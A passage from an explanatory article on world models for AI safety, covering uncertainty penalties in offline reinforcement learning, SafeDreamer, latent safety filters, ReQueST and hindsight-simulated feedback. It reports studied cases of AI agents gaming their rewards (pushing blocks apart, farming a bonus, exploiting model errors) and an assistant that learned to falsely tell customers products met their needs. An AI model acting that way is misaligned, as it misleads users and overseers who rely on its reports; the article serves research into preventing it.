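No policy can then look better in the model than it is in reality, which would have ruled out the Doom controller's trick. But the proof requires an error estimate that nobody has. Yu and colleagues acknowledged that their ensemble measure is not guaranteed to provide one, and left $\lambda$ for the user to choose.

MOPO's tests used simulated walking and running robots, with scores scaled so that random behaviour gets about 0 and an expert about 100. MOPO beat the same kind of method without the penalty on 11 of 12 datasets. For a two-legged runner with partly expert records, the penalty raised the score from 9.7 to 63.3. The exception was a dataset from a one-legged hopper, where the score fell from 56.0 to 23.7, while copying the recorded behaviour scored 111.9.

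A harder test rewarded a four-legged robot for running at a 30-degree angle when all its records came from training it to run straight ahead. The robot scored 14 points on average without the penalty and 2,531 with it, which was more than the best recorded run. The penalty therefore lets a system go beyond what it has already done where the model seems reliable.

A large enough predicted reward can outweigh MOPO's penalty, just as it can outweigh the penalty for expected loss in the disk example. MOReL, a method developed at the same time, ends the rollout once uncertainty passes a threshold. Yu and colleagues saw an advantage in using a penalty instead, because it lets a policy take a few risky steps and then return to states where uncertainty is low. The threshold is better for irreversible actions, because the policy may be unable to return after the first step.

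Either approach is only as good as its uncertainty estimate. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) compared several estimates with the true error during a rollout and found that the variance across the ensemble tracked it most closely. But *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cautions that predicted uncertainty may not match the real environment outside the data, especially when the records cover little. This is a serious limit for safety, because ensemble variance measures how much the models differ, and models that learned from the same records can share the same gap. If every archive in the disk agent's records had a backup, all the models may confidently predict that deleting archives is harmless.

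### Short rollouts and familiar ground

Another common precaution is to keep rollouts short, so that errors have little time to build up. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, found that this can backfire. When a rollout stops after $H$ steps, the agent still needs a value for everything that would come later, so it adds its own estimate, $\hat{Q}$:

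$$\hat{r}_1 + \gamma \hat{r}_2 + \dots + \gamma^{H-1}\hat{r}_H + \gamma^H \hat{Q}$$

Here $\gamma$ is a discount slightly below 1. If it is 0.99, the estimate $\hat{Q}$ has a weight of 0.95 after five steps and 0.08 after 256. With a short rollout, the result depends almost entirely on $\hat{Q}$, which tends to be too high for unfamiliar actions. Shortening the rollout can therefore replace errors in the world model with errors in the value estimate.

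Ni and colleagues dropped the penalty and the fixed limit on length. Their rollouts continued until the ensemble's disagreement exceeded the highest level found anywhere in the records, and often ran for 64 to 512 steps. They then varied one setting at a time. The average scores over 12 sets of walking and running records were:

| Change to the method | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (100 models, no penalty, cut-off at the highest recorded uncertainty) | 80.1 |
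| Cut-off at the 99th percentile of recorded uncertainty | 45.1 |
| Cut-off at the 90th percentile | 22.5 |
| Small penalty ($\lambda = 0.2$) | 80.4 |
| Large penalty ($\lambda = 5$) | 57.4 |
| 5 models instead of 100 | 65.9 |

Cutting rollouts off earlier did the most damage, even though it seems cautious. Short rollouts can still work, since established methods combine them with penalties and the best of these scored 83.6 on the same records. The effect of a penalty varied widely. It raised one hopper score from 54.2 to 105.8, but even a very small penalty cut the average on four maze tasks from 43.2 to 5.0.

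Some use of uncertainty still seems necessary. In *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a planner improved on an existing policy when it stopped rollouts where the ensemble disagreed. Without this cut-off, it did worse than the existing policy.

The value of staying close to known data depends on how much harm a mistake can do. Ni and colleagues illustrate the problem with two slot machines, where the records cover only one, which pays out half the time. With a heavy uncertainty penalty, the agent always plays the known machine. Without the penalty, it briefly tries the other and switches if that one pays better. The cautious agent misses some winnings, which is a real loss when only winnings are at stake, but would be minor if trying the unknown option could erase a company's files. The benchmarks mostly measure average reward in simulation, so a method that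 ranks highly on them may still be too risky for irreversible actions.

Cautious early training may also fail to make later training safer. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026), which studied language models rather than world models, reported that keeping a model closer to its reference behaviour during initial training could amplify later reward hacking, in which a model scores well by exploiting flaws in the reward.

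Researchers usually choose the settings for all these remedies by testing in the real environment. Ni and colleagues tuned two settings for each dataset this way, but their "real environment" was itself a simulator, so failures did no harm. As with the Doom temperature, a method that looks safe after such tuning may be much less safe when developers have to choose the settings without these tests.

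### Imagined video and physical robots

Some recent robot systems imagine the future as video. *GreenWAM* (2026) describes a model that predicts a robot's next actions and the resulting video together, so researchers could compare what it imagined with what happened. In familiar simulated scenes, the robot succeeded 86% to 96% of the time, except in the 6% of episodes with the largest prediction errors. In unfamiliar scenes, success fell from 85% when the imagined video was most accurate to 27% when it was least accurate. Difficult scenes may cause both bad predictions and failed tasks, so these figures do not prove that one causes the other. But even when accuracy was measured over only the first 100 steps, unfamiliar episodes with accurate predictions were twice as likely to succeed as those with inaccurate ones, which suggests that a robot could use early prediction errors as a warning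 to stop.

Training a robot in imagined video can reproduce the Doom problem. *HaWMPO* (2026) warns that a policy may learn to exploit the video model's mistakes instead of learning actions that work. It scores how hallucinated each imagined sequence seems so that training can account for this. *WorldSample* (2026) adds that generated video may not follow the robot's actions, which leaves a gap between practice and reality.

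Training in an imagined world can work despite the gap between that world and the real one. *WoVR* (2026) trained policies inside a world model and then ran them on physical robot arms without further practice. For one policy, average success rose by 22.3 percentage points, with 30 trials per task. This is good evidence that imagined training can transfer to real robots, but weaker evidence about safety, because a success rate does not distinguish harmless failures from harmful ones.

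Developers can also repair the model where the planner exploits it. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* proposes correcting the planner's trajectories and retraining the model on them. Ha and Schmidhuber had suggested a similar loop, in which the agent acts in the real environment and the new observations improve the model. The corrections have to come from a trusted simulator or from the real environment, where the system may have to carry out some of the bad plans to learn that they are bad.

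### Does causal structure help?

Another approach is to build a model that stays accurate on unfamiliar actions. *Outcome-Aware Agents* (Madapathi, 2026) tests whether knowledge of cause and effect helps. In its motivating example, an agent makes a valid change to a database that silently removes a rule other services depend on. The harm appears a step or two later, in something the agent did not touch directly.

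The experiments used seven artificial worlds with 10 or 20 variables, each influenced by a few of the others. An action set one variable to a chosen value, and the effects spread to other variables. For each decision, the planner simulated six candidate actions three steps ahead, discarded any that would push a particular downstream variable past a safety threshold, and chose the best remaining action. If none remained, it deferred. In a quarter of the cases, no action was safe, so deferring was correct.

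The causal model had a separate small network for each variable and learned which variables influence which. Madapathi compared it with three models that learned the whole system without this structure. He scored safety violations on a scale where 0 matches a planner that knows the true rules and 1 matches a planner that assumes actions change nothing:

| Forward model | 10 variables, one set at a time | 10 variables, two set at once | 20 variables, one set at a time |
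|---|---|---|---|
| Causal, using the observed variables | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| Best model without causal structure | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.53 |
| Causal, using variables it learned itself | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.90 |

The difference between 0.25 and 0.31 is within the noise. The advantage was clearer when actions set two variables at once, which never happened in training. A model that has learned each variable's causes separately can use them together to predict the effect of a new combination, whereas the other models have to generalise from whole situations.

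Causal structure made things worse when the model had to invent its own internal variables. An instruction to set the third observed variable then changed the third internal one, which might stand for something else. Madapathi corrected much of this from outside the model by predicting what would happen without the action, then overwriting the variables that the action sets. This cut the score from 0.68 to 0.34 and also helped the models without causal structure. For a software agent, the practical advice is to model what its actions and safety rules refer to, such as database fields or configuration values.

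The paper also withdraws the main result of its first version, which reported that the causal model reduced safety violations 36-fold compared with a Transformer, a standard type of neural network. When Madapathi reran the experiments, he found that the original model had learned no causal links. The task did not require any, because each action set the safety variable or the goal variable directly. A test of foresight has to include indirect consequences, so that a model cannot pass without understanding them. The unsafe values also lay outside the range seen in training, so the Transformer was failing to extrapolate to larger numbers. When he moved the values inside that range, its violation rate fell from 15.6% to 2.0%.

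The new results are more modest, and the conditions favoured the causal model. The artificial worlds followed the same kind of rules that the model assumes, all the safety-relevant variables were visible, and no language model was involved. Even with the true causal links supplied, about a quarter of the avoidable violations remained in the smaller worlds and a third in the larger ones. Madapathi attributes the remaining errors to noisy observations and imperfectly learned rules. His planner treated each prediction as exact, so an action predicted to stop just short of the safety threshold passed the check. He suggests adding uncertainty estimates and a safety margin so that the planner would reject such actions.

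## Learning from accidents that happen only in the model

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and adjusts its policy according to the rewards that follow. It learns to avoid collisions by colliding, usually many times. A car or robot arm that learned this way in the real world could injure people, so developers can train it in a world model instead, where the collisions are simulated.

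The world model still has to learn what a collision looks like and which actions lead to one. If all its training data show safe behaviour, it has little basis for predicting an accident. Developers therefore still need data on dangerous events, and have used crashes in a conventional simulator, recordings of real failures, and existing datasets that assign penalties to unsafe events.

### SafeDreamer: planning under a cost limit

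*SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) used simulated crashes to train an agent in Safety-Gymnasium, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot must reach targets, press buttons or push a box while avoiding obstacles and hazardous areas. The simulator gives a reward for progress and a penalty for each violation. In the main tests, the robot's only input was camera images.

SafeDreamer extends DreamerV3, an agent that learns in a world model but ignores costs. Its world model compresses the images into a latent state, a set of numbers that summarises the situation, and predicts the next latent state, the reward and the cost. The aim is to find the policy $\pi$ that achieves

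$$\max_\pi J^R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J^C(\pi) \le b$$

where $J^R$ and $J^C$ are the average total reward and cost in the world model, and $b$ is the cost limit. Unlike the disk agent's threshold, this limit applies to the average, so it allows an occasional very bad episode if most of the others are clean.

One version of SafeDreamer plans before every action:

1. It samples 500 sequences of 15 actions and runs each through the world model.
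2. It scales each sequence's predicted cost up to the length of a full episode, so a single predicted collision puts the sequence over the limit.
3. If enough sequences are under the limit, it keeps those with the highest predicted reward. Otherwise, it keeps those with the lowest predicted cost.
4. It samples new sequences similar to the ones it kept, and repeats the process for six rounds.
5. The robot carries out the first action of a sequence drawn from the final round, and planning starts again.

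The fallback in step 3 avoids a flaw in Winfield's corridor robot, which would choose the action that made the most progress if every option was dangerous.

Fifteen steps may be too few to reveal a hazard. Huang and colleagues therefore trained another network to estimate the costs that come after the rollout ends, and used a Lagrange multiplier, $\lambda$, to balance long-term cost against reward:

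$$\max_\pi \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \; J^R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J^C(\pi) - b\big)$$

The multiplier sets how heavily violations are penalized, and training raises it while violations exceed a limit chosen by the designers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one route earns a reward of 20 with 3 violations, another earns 15 with 1, and the limit is 2. A route's score is its reward minus the multiplier for each violation above the limit, or plus the multiplier for each violation below it. At a multiplier of 1, the routes score 19 and 16, so the agent takes the first and breaks the limit. Training then raises the multiplier, and once it passes 2.5, the second route scores higher and the agent stays within the limit.

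Another version uses the multiplier to train a policy on imagined rollouts, so the finished agent can act without planning. After two million training steps on five image-based tasks, this version earned about as much reward as LAMBDA, an earlier world-model agent, with 94.3% lower cost. The reward matters because a robot can avoid accidents by standing still. In two tasks that used numerical readings instead of images, methods without a world model reduced their costs but struggled to earn much reward.

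One baseline planned with the simulator itself, so its predictions were exact, but it still struggled to stay safe among moving obstacles. Huang and colleagues attributed this to its short planning horizon and its lack of any estimate of safety violations beyond that horizon. It also compared only 150 plans at a time, which may have contributed.

They also tested SafeDreamer on three driving tasks:

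| Simulated task | Agent | Reward or arrival rate | Cost per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car racing, with a cost for skidding | DreamerV3 | 775 | 580 |
| | SafeDreamer | 763 | 0.04 |
| Formula One track, with barriers to avoid | DreamerV3 | 32.2 | 56.4 |
| | SafeDreamer | 25.3 | 0.43 |
| Traffic, with a cost for collisions or leaving the road | Policy without a world model | 72% | 14.1 |
| | SafeDreamer | 100% | 2.2 |

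Avoiding skids barely reduced the reward, while avoiding the Formula One barriers reduced it by about a fifth. In traffic, SafeDreamer reached its destination in all ten tests but still had about two violations per trip, even though it was tested on the same road it had trained on.

SafeDreamer had accidents in its "real" environment as well as in its model. It began with random actions, then kept adding its own experience, including its collisions, to the training data. The collisions did no harm because the environment was a simulator. The agent trains separately on each task, so a new task means new collisions.

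Huang and colleagues believed that SafeDreamer was the first method to incur almost no safety penalties on this benchmark using images alone. Wang and colleagues still list it as a representative defence in their October 2026 survey. Later work has improved on it mainly by removing some of its requirements rather than by raising its scores. For example, *VLM-SAFE* (2025) trains a driving policy in a world model learned from a fixed dataset labelled with safety penalties, which avoids new trial and error on the road. Latent safety filters separate safety from the task, so one filter can protect many policies.

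### Finding the point of no return

Some accidents are easy to see but hard to define mathematically. Anyone can tell that sweets have spilled from a bag, but it would be very difficult to write equations for how a robot's gripper, the soft bag and the sweets affect one another. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) presents a filter that learns about such failures from images.

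For their main experiment, they recorded 1,300 sequences of a robot arm near an open bag of Skittles. The arm moved at random in 1,000 of them, lifted the bag safely in 150, and spilled sweets in the other 150. The team trained a world model on these recordings and labelled the images that showed a spill. A classifier trained on these labels gives each latent state $z$ a safety score $\ell(z)$, which is negative if the state is a failure.

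The classifier recognises a spill only once it has happened, which is too late to prevent it. If the robot yanks the closed end of the bag upwards, the sweets may be certain to fall before any have left the bag. The filter therefore needs a value $V(z)$ that also takes account of what the robot can still do:

$$V(z) = \min\Big\{\ell(z),\ \max_a \mathbb{E}\big[V(\hat{z}')\big]\Big\}$$

Here $\hat{z}'$ is the predicted next state after action $a$, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the possible next states if the model predicts more than one. The value is the lower of the state's current safety score and the value the robot can expect after its best action. If the value is negative, the model predicts that the robot will fail whatever it does.

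The calculation starts with the failed states and works backwards, repeatedly adding every state from which all actions lead to a state already included. Suppose the bag is still full and its safety score is 0.8, but the robot's three possible actions lead to states with values of −0.3, −0.5 and −0.6. The best of these is −0.3, so the current state also gets −0.3, even though nothing has spilled.

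Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up rewards, so later success can compensate for an accident. Taking the minimum prevents this, because the worst moment determines the value.

In a simulated test, a robot had to pick up a block from between two others without toppling them. During one failed attempt, the value function detected the failure at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, and the classifier detected it at step 28, when they had fallen over.

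Engineers call this method Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. They can solve the equation almost exactly when a few numbers describe the system, but each latent state in the Skittles experiment contained about 98,000. Nakamura and colleagues therefore used reinforcement learning to approximate the values inside the world model. They checked the approximation on a simulated car, for which they could also compute the exact answer. The image-based safety policy avoided a collision from 240 of the 250 starting states where one was avoidable, compared with 246 for a policy that learned with the car's true position and motion.

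### How the filter overrides a policy

Before the robot carries out an action, the filter predicts the next latent state and checks its value:

$$a_t^{\text{exec}} = \begin{cases} a_t^{\text{task}} & \text{if } V(\hat{z}_{t+1}) > \epsilon \\ \pi^{\text{safe}}(z_t) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If the value is above a small margin $\epsilon$, the task policy's action goes ahead. Otherwise, the safety policy $\pi^{\text{safe}}$ picks the action with the highest safety value. The e-pucks simulated ten seconds for each possible action, but this filter looks only one step ahead because the value already includes an estimate of what can happen later. The filter ran 15 times a second on the robot arm.

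In the Skittles experiment, the team deliberately trained a poor policy on demonstrations of lifting the bag by its closed end. They had sealed the opening inside the bag, so these demonstrations never showed a spill. With an open bag, the policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs. With the filter, it spilled them in 4, and in 3 of those only one sweet fell out. A competent policy dropped a single sweet both with and without the filter, so the filter did not interfere with it. The difference for the poor policy is large, though fifteen runs is a small sample.

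The same filter also worked when a person operated the arm by remote control. It blocked a sharp upward pull on the closed end, slowed side-to-side movements, and let the operator lift the bag by its open end.

In the simulated block task, filtering also worked better than penalising accidents during training. Over 50 attempts, a policy trained with such a penalty toppled a block 36% of the time and succeeded 64%. With the filter, these figures were 20% and 80%. Another filter, which estimated the risk of failure, toppled blocks in 22% of attempts at its stricter setting but failed to finish the task in 70%.

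The team would have to compute the values again for each new kind of failure. *AnySafe* (2025) avoids this by training a filter on many possible safety constraints, so a user can specify one with an image while the robot is in use.

### Confident errors in unfamiliar situations

The Skittles filter still worked with bags of a different colour and with a black tablecloth, but it failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bag. The M&M's bags were stiffer, and some of the sweets had a different weight. Nakamura and colleagues suspected that the vision system recognised the similarity between the bags, but that the world model could not predict how the M&M's bags would behave.

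A gap in the training data can also make a filter too cautious. When the simulated car's world model was trained on data with no right turns, the filter treated states that required one as unsafe. The opposite error is more dangerous because the filter allows an unsafe action.

Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, trained a world model on recordings in which a car never entered one of two forbidden areas. When the imagined car drove into that area, the model predicted that the car would jump to a safe place. A filter trained on these rollouts would learn that driving into the area was harmless.

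Their solution, called UNISafe, treats an unfamiliar prediction as a failure. It measures model uncertainty, $u$, by the disagreement within an ensemble of small networks. The safety score becomes

$$\tilde{\ell}(z,u) = \min\{\ell(z),\ \kappa(\epsilon_u - u)\}$$

where $\epsilon_u$ is the highest acceptable uncertainty and $\kappa$ is a positive constant. If $u$ exceeds $\epsilon_u$, the score is negative, however safe the predicted state looks. The backward calculation then also marks states from which the robot could not avoid unfamiliar territory. Unlike MOPO's penalty, this one cannot be outweighed by a large reward.

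Seo and colleagues measured the uncertainty of each predicted transition, because a safe state invented by the model can look familiar. In a test with the simulated car, their method recognised 95% of unsafe states, compared with 56% for a method that checked only whether the predicted state looked familiar. The detection rate also depended on the threshold, which they set using recordings held back from training. When they raised it by 0.3, the rate fell from 95% to 43%.

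This test used no recordings of failure, which suggests that unfamiliarity can sometimes stand in for data about danger. It was less effective in a harder simulated task, in which a robot arm had to pull out the middle block of a stack of three. The results over 1,000 starting positions were:

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% |
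| Unfamiliar predictions only | 71% | 28% | 1% |
| Both (UNISafe) | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| Both, without separating randomness from ignorance | 54% | 18% | 28% |

UNISafe had a third fewer failures than the original filter but intervened in about 38% of steps instead of 7%. The last version had slightly fewer failures but left many more attempts unfinished, because it also stopped in response to ordinary randomness.

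Seo and colleagues then tested UNISafe on a physical robot playing Jenga, using 720 recordings that included 90 failures. They replayed 50 action sequences that had made the tower collapse, and UNISafe prevented more of the collapses than the original filter did. However, UNISafe does not guarantee against failure. Its calibration limits false alarms in familiar situations, but its predictions can still be wrong there.

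### When the models agree but are wrong

Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, tested a case where all the networks in an ensemble had the same gap. They trained a world model on a simulated car, then added a slippery area where the car moved 1.5 times faster than before. The networks still agreed because they had all learned the old speed, and the earlier filters let the car hit an obstacle.

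Their own filter compares each prediction with what the robot observes next. It uses the recent errors to set a distance $q$, then takes the worst value within that distance of the predicted state:

$$\bar{V}(\hat{z}_{t+1}) = \min_{\lVert z-\hat{z}_{t+1}\rVert \le q} V(z)$$

When the car began to slide, the errors grew, $q$ increased, and the filter steered away in time. Cao and Bansal also report fewer failures in further tests in simulation and on hardware. The filter starts with a large $q$ because it has no observations yet, and becomes less cautious if its predictions prove accurate. This works well if the first sign of trouble is mild, but helps less when an action's first unexpected result is the accident itself, as can happen when gripping an unusually fragile glass.

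Filters can also be too cautious because the latent state leaves out the detail that separates safe actions from unsafe ones. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) divide recorded situations and actions into groups that look similar in the latent state. If a group contains 30 safe actions and one unsafe action, a filter that makes one decision per group can stop the unsafe action only by refusing all 31. The share of safe actions that fall in such mixed groups is therefore the minimum share this kind of filter must refuse to stop every recorded unsafe action.

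Researchers compared three designs in a navigation task, each calibrated to the same limit on missed hazards. The first added a safety classifier to an existing world model, the second used safety labels while training the world model, and the third trained a separate vision network on safety labels alone. The separate network refused the fewest safe actions and let the robot reach the most goals. A world model that predicts well in general may therefore not be the best source of information for a safety check.

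### Unlikely futures that should change the decision

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems*, argue that developers should focus less on predicting the most likely future and more on finding credible futures that would change the decision. Their main example is a car turning left across traffic with part of its view blocked. The road will probably be clear, but a pedestrian could step out from behind the obstruction, and that possibility may be the reason not to accelerate.

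They propose testing whether a predicted future matters by removing it while keeping the task, the possible actions and the horizon fixed. The future matters if its removal changes which action ranks highest, which actions are acceptable, or how much evidence the car needs before it acts. The pedestrian occupies only a few pixels of a predicted video but could make the car wait or creep forward for a better view, while a passing cloud might alter every pixel without affecting the decision.

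Ma and colleagues say that risk has to influence what the world model learns from the start. If training favours common events and realistic pictures, the model may discard details such as a blocked view or a lack of room to swerve. A risk score added later cannot reliably recover that information. They suggest training the model to predict risks and chances of recovery as well as what happens next.

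The argument is convincing about what to look for but doesn't settle how to find it. A system can imagine a disaster after almost any action, and if it tried to avoid them all, it would be as paralysed as the corridor robot with too long a horizon. Ma and colleagues would consider only futures supported by evidence, such as current observations or past near misses. That is sensible, but there may be no such evidence for a new kind of hazard. They acknowledge that better probability estimates cannot reveal a hazard that the model does not represent at all.

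Their paper is a proposal without experiments, but the SafeDreamer tests offer some related evidence. Giving unsafe events more weight when training the cost predictor appeared to help reduce costs, probably because such events are rare in the data. But costs did not fall when Huang and colleagues stopped training the world model to reconstruct its camera images. General prediction still seems to matter, and Ma and colleagues would add safety objectives to it rather than replace it.

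Researchers warn that oversampling rare events distorts a model's probabilities, so developers have to correct them afterwards. In the Skittles recordings, for example, half of the demonstrated lifts ended in a spill, far more than a competent robot would cause.

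## People judging behaviour the machine has only imagined

Nakamura and colleagues had to record 150 real spills to teach their filter what a spill looks like. If a world model can already predict an accident, it can generate one for a person to label instead. People judge behaviour the system has only imagined, and it learns what they want before it acts. For example, if the disk agent's user marks the predicted loss of the contracts as unacceptable, the agent can learn to leave such folders alone without first deleting the contracts.

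People's judgements then supply the outcome evaluator. Nobody has to list every kind of harm in advance, because the judges only have to recognise harm when they see it.

### How ReQueST chooses what to show

Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, developed an algorithm of this kind called ReQueST (reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization). It works as follows:

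1. The agent explores with random actions. The recordings train a generative model, which can produce imagined sequences of states and actions and estimate how likely each one is.
2. The algorithm uses this model to build sequences worth asking about, and the user labels every transition in them as good, unsafe or neutral.
3. The labels train a reward model, an outcome evaluator that predicts how the user would label a new transition. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the user is satisfied with its predictions.
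4. The agent plans with the world model and the reward model, and acts.

For a sequence $\tau$ that starts in state $s_0$, the generative model estimates

$$p(\tau) \propto p(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{T-1} p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

The first factor is the probability of the starting state, and the world model supplies the rest.

The reward model is an ensemble of four networks. Each gives a probability for every label, and the algorithm averages them to get $p(c)$ for label $c$. The predicted reward is

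$$\hat{r} = \sum_c p(c)\,R_c$$

where $R_c$ is a fixed reward for each label. In a navigation task, Reddy and colleagues used 1 for good, 0 for neutral and −10 for unsafe. If the ensemble gives a transition an 80% chance of being good and a 20% chance of being unsafe, its reward is 0.8 − 2 = −1.2, which is worse than doing something neutral.

A person can label only so many sequences. Ideally the algorithm would pick those whose labels would improve the agent most, but this is too hard to compute. Reddy and colleagues used four simpler criteria and built a separate sequence for each. In a car-racing game they produced these examples:

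| The algorithm looks for | Purpose | Imagined behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Greatest disagreement within the ensemble | Get labels where the reward model is unsure | The car drives to the edge of the road and slows down |
| Highest predicted reward | Find bad behaviour that the reward model wrongly likes | The car drives along the road and takes a bend |
| Lowest predicted reward | Collect examples of danger, which ordinary driving rarely supplies | The car leaves the road as fast as possible |
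| Greatest difference from earlier examples | Cover more of what could happen | The car stays still |

Writing $J(\tau)$ for the score on one of these criteria, the algorithm shows the user the sequence

$$\tau_{\text{query}} = \arg\max_\tau \big[\,J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau)\,\big]$$

The constant $\lambda$ sets how realistic the sequence must be. If $\lambda$ is too low, the user may be unable to tell what is happening, and if it is too high, the user sees only ordinary behaviour.

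As in planning, searching for the highest predicted reward turns up errors, but here a person checks the results and can correct the reward model before the agent relies on it.

In the navigation task, the agent had to reach a goal and avoid a trap. It started far from the trap in training but close to it in the test. When the user labelled only states the agent had visited, the agent never learned about the trap, and 75% of test runs failed. ReQueST could query the user about any position. Its reward model recognised 100% of the unsafe states, and its agent never entered the trap. Early on, the reward model wrongly predicted a higher reward for continuing past the goal than for stopping there. This error showed up in the queries with the highest predicted reward, and the user's labels corrected it.

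These results are better evidence about choosing questions than about imagining danger. The "users" were programs that always gave the correct label. In the navigation task, Reddy and colleagues also wrote the world model by hand, and each query was a single jump from the start to any point on the map, even one the agent could not have reached in one step. The car-racing game was a harder test because it used images and a learned world model. Unrealistic queries were incomprehensible there, so the team had to restrict queries to those that were possible under the world model. ReQueST still outperformed the methods that used only real driving. In the navigation task, however, it had no advantage when the agent started from the same place in training and testing.

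### Real people in a 3D world

The random exploration in ReQueST's first step can cause accidents. In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) replaced it with recordings of people who already knew how to stay safe, and replaced the simulated users with real ones.

The agent saw a simulated arena from a first-person view and had to eat three apples, one of them behind a gate. In one version, it could fall off the edge. Twenty contractors spent eight hours each exploring the arena, with instructions not to fall. Their recordings were used to train a world model that predicted future images.

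One contractor then spent ten hours watching imagined clips and drawing a curve under each to show how well the agent was doing at every moment. The curve rose as the agent approached an apple and dropped to the minimum when the agent came too close to the edge. The first 500 clips showed random actions, and another 200 showed behaviour that the reward model scored especially high or low.

Training the ReQueST agent involved between 3 and 20 times fewer falls than training a standard agent by trial and error, and all of them were by contractors during the recording sessions. Even in the best case, the standard agent fell more than 900 times before it learned not to fall. However, the standard agent ate all three apples, while the ReQueST agent ate two on average.

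Rahtz and colleagues also trained a version without any recordings of falls, and its agent was about as safe. This was possible because the contractor marked closeness to the edge as bad, so the reward model did not need examples of falls. Some dangers have no such warning signs. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, where everything is fine until the grip opens. They suggest practising with plastic cups and hoping that the model generalises to porcelain.

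A second version of the arena tested whether the agent would tamper with its own reward. The standard agent's reward depended on the distance between two red blocks, and the agent soon learned to push them apart and ignore the apples. Only the ReQueST agent, whose contractor had marked contact with the blocks as bad, could do the task. This worked because the tampering was easy to see, and Rahtz and colleagues warned that future systems may tamper in ways that people cannot recognise.

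Poor image quality caused many of the agent's failures. Apples appeared and disappeared, and some long rollouts became a jumble of colours. Contractors had instructions to give a neutral score when a clip was too blurry to understand. The Jenga robot's filter, by contrast, treated unfamiliar predictions as failures, which is safer when a mistake is irreversible.

The agent also exploited a hand-written rule. To reward eating an apple, the team added a bonus whenever the predicted reward rose above 0.7 and then fell below 0.1 within 15 steps, as it would when the apple vanished. The agent learned to collect the bonus repeatedly by walking up to an apple and turning sharply away. The contractor's curves did not prevent this because the bonus was added separately.

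In principle, developers could test the finished agent inside the world model before letting it act. Rahtz and colleagues could not do this reliably because their model did not stay coherent for a whole episode, and they wrote that it would need better video models.

*Discovering Generalizable Spatial Goal Representations via Graph-based Active Reward Learning* (2022) used ReQueST as a comparison method, but gave it an exact physics simulator instead of a learned world model. Two projects from 2025 pursue related aims with newer models. One trains chatbots using feedback on imagined outcomes, and the other rehearses robot actions in generated video.

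### Judging the outcome instead of the advice

Developers commonly train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare or rate answers and the chatbot learns to produce the ones they prefer. If the answer is advice, the person rating it has to guess how following it would turn out, and the chatbot can influence that guess. For example, a shopping assistant that exaggerates a television's features may get a high rating from a customer who has not used it yet.

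Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, proposed reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. After the assistant gives advice, a world model simulates what the customer does and what happens next, and the evaluator rates the assistant only after seeing this outcome. The two kinds of feedback estimate different quantities:

$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b^H}\big[U(s)\big], \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P^W}\big[U(s)\big]$$

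$U(s)$ is how well things turn out for the customer if the true situation is $s$. The first formula averages $U(s)$ over what the customer believes after the conversation, $b^H$, which the assistant can distort. The second averages it over the world model's estimate, $P^W$, which developers can keep separate from anything the assistant said. The world model's estimate may be wrong, but the assistant can't make it less accurate by lying to the customer.

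In the main experiment, a simulated customer wanted a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and had to ask the assistant which of three products had it. The customer scored 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product without the feature. For a suitable product, the score was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. A customer who paid $1,250 when the cheapest suitable product cost $1,000 would score 0.8.

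The assistant was Llama-2-7b, a small open language model. A larger one, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer and judge and simulated the outcomes. One variant used the assistant's own model as the simulator instead. The results after training were:

| Feedback used in training | Satisfaction (−1 to 1) | True benefit to the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately after the advice | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After an outcome simulated by the larger model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
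| After an outcome simulated by the assistant's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

An average benefit of −0.71 means that at least 71% of customers bought something without the feature they needed, yet satisfaction was almost perfect. The assistant had learned to claim that products met requirements when they did not. Hindsight made the average benefit positive even with the weaker simulator.

Liang and colleagues then tested assistants with 200 people. These assistants used a newer model, Llama-3-8b, and had still learned from simulated customers. Participants rated the assistant after deciding what to buy, and again after buyers learned whether the product met their requirement. Buyers could then keep or return the product, and the researchers calculated the regret rate from these choices.

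| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first row is the most worrying for anyone who relies on people to judge plans, because participants rated the misleading assistant about as highly as the better one before they knew the outcome.

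The study is good evidence that hindsight training produced a more useful assistant. It does not test how well people judge simulated outcomes, because the participants learned the true result. The outcome was also easy to simulate, since it depended on one listed feature. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple query to a language model may not capture processes with many stages.

They also worked out how much a limited horizon can distort the feedback. If the simulation stops after $N$ steps, whatever happens later can change the comparison between two assistants by at most

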